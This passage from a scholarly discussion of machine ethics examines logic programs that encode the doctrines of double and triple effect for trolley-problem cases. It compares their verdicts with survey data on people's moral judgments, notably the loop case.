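Two agents at the switch in the loop case could divert the trolley for different reasons. One wants to turn it away from the five and goes ahead because the man will keep it from coming back. The other has a grudge against the man and wants to kill him. The tracks, the people and the action are the same, so the program is the same, and its triple-effect rule permits both acts. Kamm's doctrine forbids intending the evil, so it should condemn the second agent. A defender could reply that permissibility depends on whether an agent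 could have done the act for an acceptable reason, not on this agent's actual reason. That view is coherent, but it makes the contrast between "because" and "in order that" a fact about the case rather than the agent.

The cart case has the opposite mismatch. Pushing the cart puts the fat man on the track, but the agent does not know that he is inside. Saptawijaya and Pereira say that triple effect permits the push because the agent pushed the cart and not the man. The statement "if nobody had pushed the cart, the trolley would not have hit him" is valid, so the verdict depends on how the programmer names the act. The program would give the same answer for an agent who knew about the man and chose that cart for his weight, because it does not record what the agent knew.

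It is also unclear which acts count as putting someone there. Kamm permits the diversion in Parfit's lever case. Neither that case nor Drop Man involves a push in addition to the switch, so a rule against extra acts would permit both. But in both cases the trolley would not have hit the man if he had not fallen, so a rule against any act that brings him there would forbid both. To permit only Parfit's case, the programmer would have to choose a different statement for each.

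Berreby and colleagues leave triple effect to future work because it requires a way to express intention. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) argue more broadly that both logic-programming approaches are "extensional" and so not expressive enough for states such as knowledge, belief and intention. In an extensional logic, one can always replace a name with another name for the same thing. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer but does not know that Moe is. If knowledge is an ordinary predicate, replacing "the knife's owner" with "Moe" implies that the detective does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction.

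In the loop case, the trolley programs fail to distinguish the two agents at the switch because they don't state what either agent intends. Swapping one name for another name of the same thing is a real obstacle to reasoning about minds in general, but it can't happen in these programs because they give each thing only one name.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system has separate operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Its conditions for double effect resemble Mangan's four, except that the net benefit must exceed a numerical threshold.

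Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate the need for a separate condition on intention with two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. The cars have the same options and assign the same values to outcomes, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Hitting the dog violates double effect for that car and satisfies it for the other, a difference the counterfactual test could not detect.

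Their simulations make little use of this advantage. They ran two scenarios, each with two people on the main track and one person who might die. The agent can throw a switch in one scenario and push the person in front of the trolley in the other. Neither contains a loop. The system permits the switch and forbids the push, and the two differ only on the condition about means. To test that condition, the system deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. This is close to Thomson's vanishing test, and a backup brake would defeat it too. Both scenarios satisfy the condition on intention, so the system treats an agent who pushes someone in front of a trolley as not intending the death.

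This creates a problem for Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's account of triple effect. They describe the doctrine as allowing harm as a means so long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm, and they say their formalisation covers it. But if the condition about means no longer applies, the push meets all the others, so triple effect would permit it, whereas Kamm's doctrine forbids it. To avoid this, the system would have to derive from the pusher's plan that the pusher intends the collision, without deriving the same about the agent at the loop. In the simulations, the programmers supply an obligation to save the two people, and the agent's intention comes from that obligation.

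## Do the programs' verdicts match what people judge?

Pereira and Saptawijaya say that their programs' results match what most people judge. They compare the results with a table of six verdicts taken from Mikhail, and the double-effect programs reproduce all six, including "impermissible" for Loop Track. But the table gives only one verdict per case, so it doesn't show that people were almost evenly divided on Loop Track.

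### Universal moral grammar

The verdicts come from research on universal moral grammar, the hypothesis that people judge acts by rules they often cannot state, much as speakers follow a grammar they could not write down. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke adapted the linguist Noam Chomsky's questions about language to ask what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it and how they use it. They proposed that part of this knowledge is a mental system of rules and principles. Hauser also compared morality to language. He and Mikhail both thought double effect was probably one of the rules, which is why Pereira and Saptawijaya chose it for their programs.

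Mikhail also connects the trolley cases with the law of battery, which prohibits harmful contact with another person. In *Any Animal Whatever* (2013), he argues that people unconsciously classify an act as battery, and that this classification produces both the judgment and the emotion. The argument is a reply to the psychologist Joshua Greene, whose brain scans linked judgments about "personal" dilemmas, such as Footbridge, to regions associated with emotion. Mikhail points out that 22 of Greene's 25 personal dilemmas describe purposeful battery or intentional homicide. The emotion could therefore be a response to recognising a serious wrong.

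The double-effect programs fit this account fairly well because they test for intentional killing by checking whether a human body stops or slows the trolley, not whether the man has to die.

### The figures behind the verdicts

*Six Trolley Problem Experiments* (Mikhail 2011) dates the original studies to 1995–1999, when Mikhail was working with Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May 2014) cites Mikhail's 2007 article, in which 62% of participants thought it permissible to throw the switch in Man-in-front and 48% thought so in Loop Track. The "impermissible" verdict for Loop Track therefore reflects a split of about 52 to 48.

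Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put the cases to a much larger group. About 5,000 people from 120 countries, most of them American, answered on a website, the Moral Sense Test, between September 2003 and January 2004. Each person read three dilemmas and a control scenario. The researchers excluded the 2.7% who, in the control, accepted a death that the agent could have avoided without any downside. They compared only each person's first answer, so that judging one case could not affect the answer to another.

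In this study, 89% of participants thought it permissible to turn the train in Bystander, and 11% thought it permissible to shove the man in Footbridge. The figures were 56% for Loop Track and 72% for Man-in-front. The difference between Bystander and Footbridge was much larger than the difference between Loop Track and Man-in-front, though both were statistically significant. The effect sizes were 0.78 and 0.17, on a measure where 0.1 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as large.

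The smaller difference is the better evidence for double effect. Footbridge differs from Bystander in several ways, since the agent also touches the victim and exposes him to a new threat. Hauser and colleagues designed the other pair to differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and the responses to those two cases differ by 16 percentage points. However, the responses to Bystander and Man-in-front differ by 17 points, although double effect treats the man's death as a side effect in both. Some factor outside the doctrine therefore had about as large an effect on people's answers as the distinction between means and side effects.

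It is also hard to tell how many individuals draw the distinction. When the same people judged Loop Track and Man-in-front in one session, only 5.8% gave different answers, presumably because the descriptions were so alike. The researchers then wrote to people who had seen only one of the two cases and had given the answer that double effect predicts. An average of 20 weeks passed between the two judgments. Of the 207 who replied, 33% permitted the act in Man-in-front and forbade it in Loop Track.

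That 33% overstates how common the pattern is, because the researchers did not write to anyone whose first answer went against the doctrine. If the number of replies for each case was proportional to the number of people who had seen it, about 19% of the whole group would show the pattern. Some of those people may just have become more or less strict over the 20 weeks. A change that fitted double effect would have counted in its favour, but the design left no way to count changes in the other direction.

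Most people could not adequately explain their answers. Hauser and colleagues counted an explanation as sufficient if it correctly identified any factual difference between the cases and gave that as the reason. Among the 330 people who permitted the act in Bystander but not in Footbridge and gave usable explanations, 30% gave a sufficient one. The figure was 41% among those who had read moral philosophy and 27% among the rest. For Loop Track and Man-in-front, only 23 explanations were usable, and three of those were sufficient. The researchers concluded that double effect may guide people's judgments without their awareness. If so, a program that applies the doctrine could match people's verdicts even though most people would not cite the doctrine as their reason.

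### The conflict over the loop

In the loop case, the triple-effect program agrees with the majority in Hauser's figures, but the double-effect program does not. In a 2017 paper, Pereira and Saptawijaya cite that 56% majority when they present triple effect as a possible justification for diverting the trolley. They also cite Hauser's study there as using double effect to explain judgments that people from diverse populations share.

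Neither doctrine explains all of the study's results. Triple effect permits throwing the switch in both Loop Track and Man-in-front, so it does not explain why fewer people accept it in Loop Track. Double effect explains the direction of that difference, but it forbids throwing the switch in Loop Track, which most people accepted. Neither doctrine explains why 28% rejected the act in Man-in-front, since both permit it.

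The majority verdict on the loop case also depends on who is asked. Diverting the train seemed permissible to 61% of women, but to only 49% of men and 48% of people in their twenties. A program built to match the majority could therefore need one verdict for women and another for men. Yet women and men were both more willing to permit the act in Man-in-front, by 14 and 19 percentage points respectively. A program that answers only "permissible" or "impermissible" cannot express this shared judgment that the loop case is worse.

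### Other rules that fit the same answers

Hauser and colleagues name two other distinctions that could explain the difference between Bystander and Footbridge. People may object to harming someone by direct physical contact, or they may think it worse to introduce a new threat than to redirect an existing one. As strict rules, these would give the following verdicts, with a fall from a bridge counting as a new threat:

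| Case | Mikhail's verdict | Thought it permissible, Hauser and colleagues | Double effect | Triple effect | No harm by contact | No new threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Permissible | 89% | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Footbridge | Impermissible | 11% | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Loop Track | Impermissible | 56% | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
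| Man-in-front | Permissible | 72% | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Drop Man | Impermissible | – | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Collapse Bridge | Permissible | – | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

Triple effect and the two rival rules match the majority's judgment in all four of Hauser's cases, while double effect matches it in three. Of Mikhail's other two verdicts, the one on Drop Man counts against the rule about contact, and the one on Collapse Bridge counts against the rule about new threats. Neither rival rule explains the difference between Loop Track and Man-in-front.

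More than one of these factors may affect people's judgments. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) investigated three principles separately. Under these principles, harm is worse when someone causes it by acting than by failing to act, when it is a means rather than a side effect, and when it involves physical contact. The principles compare harms without forbidding any act. The trolley programs turn the principle about means into a prohibition. They also treat acting and failing to act differently, since letting five people die never counts as a killing, but they have no rule about contact.

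Greene and colleagues found that intention and personal force interact, according to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. How much it matters to people that a harm is a means depends on whether the agent uses bodily force on the victim. This could explain why people object strongly to shoving the man in Footbridge but much less to diverting the trolley onto him in Loop Track. A program could represent this interaction if it had a fact about force and some way to grade its verdicts.

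May also reviews studies that did not reproduce the loop result. Waldmann and Dieterich found that people tended to permit diverting the trolley in a loop case and rated it no differently from an ordinary switch case. The victims in their cases were injured rather than killed, so the study was not an exact repetition. Greene and colleagues followed Mikhail's versions of Loop Track and Man-in-front more closely and also found no significant difference. Waldmann and Dieterich suggested that Mikhail's result came from his wording, which called the man a "heavy object" in Loop Track but not in Man-in-front. That could have made diverting the trolley seem less humane.

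The distinction may still have an effect despite these failures. May notes that the later studies may have been too small to detect it, and that several experiments with other dilemmas found that people judge harm more severely when it is a means. However, the differences were often small, and many of those experiments recorded answers on a scale. May therefore favours a modest principle that harming someone as a means is worse if all else is equal, which fits the evidence better than an outright prohibition. May also suggests that this principle may be part of a broader concern with how involved an agent is in bringing about a bad outcome.

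### Later surveys

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey with a loop case. The survey collected answers from 70,000 people in ten languages through the Moral Machine website between June 2017 and March 2019. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one man in Bystander, 72% in Loop Track and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but willingness to sacrifice the man varied widely and was much lower in China and Japan than in the United States.

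These results make the standard of "what most people judge" harder to apply. A narrow majority chose to shove the man in Footbridge, which both doctrines forbid. Awad and colleagues asked "What should the man in blue do?", whereas Hauser asked whether the act was permissible. The participants had also chosen to visit the website, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. But Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of the sacrifice in cases like Footbridge has risen in recent decades. If it has, a program that matched the majority when Mikhail ran the first experiments might not match it now.

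The survey is weaker evidence about double effect than its size suggests. It had no Man-in-front case, so the nine-point difference between Bystander and Loop Track could come partly from the layout of the tracks. Hauser's participants were less willing to act in Man-in-front than in Bystander, even though neither case uses the man as a means.

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated Hauser's study in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project. According to FORRT's *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, an entry in an atlas of replications, their result was consistent with double effect, but the effect was about half as large as in the original (1.35 against 2.50). The original figure corresponds to the difference between Bystander and Footbridge, converted to another scale, so the comparison does not isolate the distinction between harm as a means and harm as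 a side effect. Awad and colleagues report the project's loop results for 19 countries. People preferred acting in Bystander to acting in Loop Track in 17 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of them. In the other two, the difference was reversed but not significant.

The order of the cases varies much less across surveys than the percentages do. People are most willing to act in Bystander, less willing in Loop Track, and least willing in Footbridge. A program could be tested against that order if it ranked the cases. The ACORDA programs rank only the options within one case, so they cannot show that diverting the trolley is worse in Loop Track than in Bystander.

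### What agreement with known verdicts can show

Pereira and Saptawijaya knew Mikhail's verdicts before they wrote the programs, and they chose a doctrine that seemed to fit those verdicts. The programs returned the same six verdicts, which showed that the rules were consistent and worked as intended. This was a useful check, since a wrong label or a missing rule could have produced a different answer. But the match gives almost no further support to double effect as an account of how people judge.

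A stronger test would use new cases. The programmers would fix the rules, run the programs, and only then ask people for their judgments. The variants with a rock and the loop with a shove would be good candidates, because none of these surveys reports figures for them. The test would also have to include simple cases, such as the one with an empty side track, which the printed Bystander program gets wrong.

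In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) raises a more basic objection to judging machines by their answers to dilemmas. A machine-learning benchmark consists of a dataset and a way to score performance on it. If the data are people's answers to trolley problems, the score measures how closely a machine agrees with those people, not how ethical it is. LaCroix thinks researchers often confuse the two. The main example is self-driving cars, for which some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine later proposed a system that would make ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes.

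LaCroix argues that people who use dilemmas as benchmarks misunderstand what dilemmas are for. Philosophers vary the details of a case until intuitions change, then look for a principle that would explain the change. They conclude only that if someone has these intuitions, the principle explains why. In LaCroix's view, a dilemma has no right answer by design, so it cannot supply the correct answers that a benchmark needs.

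That last step is open to doubt. A problem can be difficult by design and still have a right answer, and Thomson and Kamm both argue for particular answers to the loop case. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could serve as a test if philosophers had established which moral theory was correct. But the main objection does not depend on whether right answers exist, because a survey would not establish them even if they did. The view of 56% of a website's visitors cannot settle whether Kamm or Otsuka is right about the loop.

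LaCroix mentions Pereira and Saptawijaya only in a footnote, and the objection applies to them only in part. They compare their results with people's judgments, which a survey can measure, and they use double effect to explain a pattern of intuitions, which LaCroix considers a proper use of dilemmas. The objection would apply fully if they took the match as evidence that a program acts ethically. Their planned toolkit does not require that inference, since each program should be tested on whether it follows the doctrine its user has chosen. A program for double effect, for example, should forbid diverting the trolley in Loop Track even if most people would permit it.
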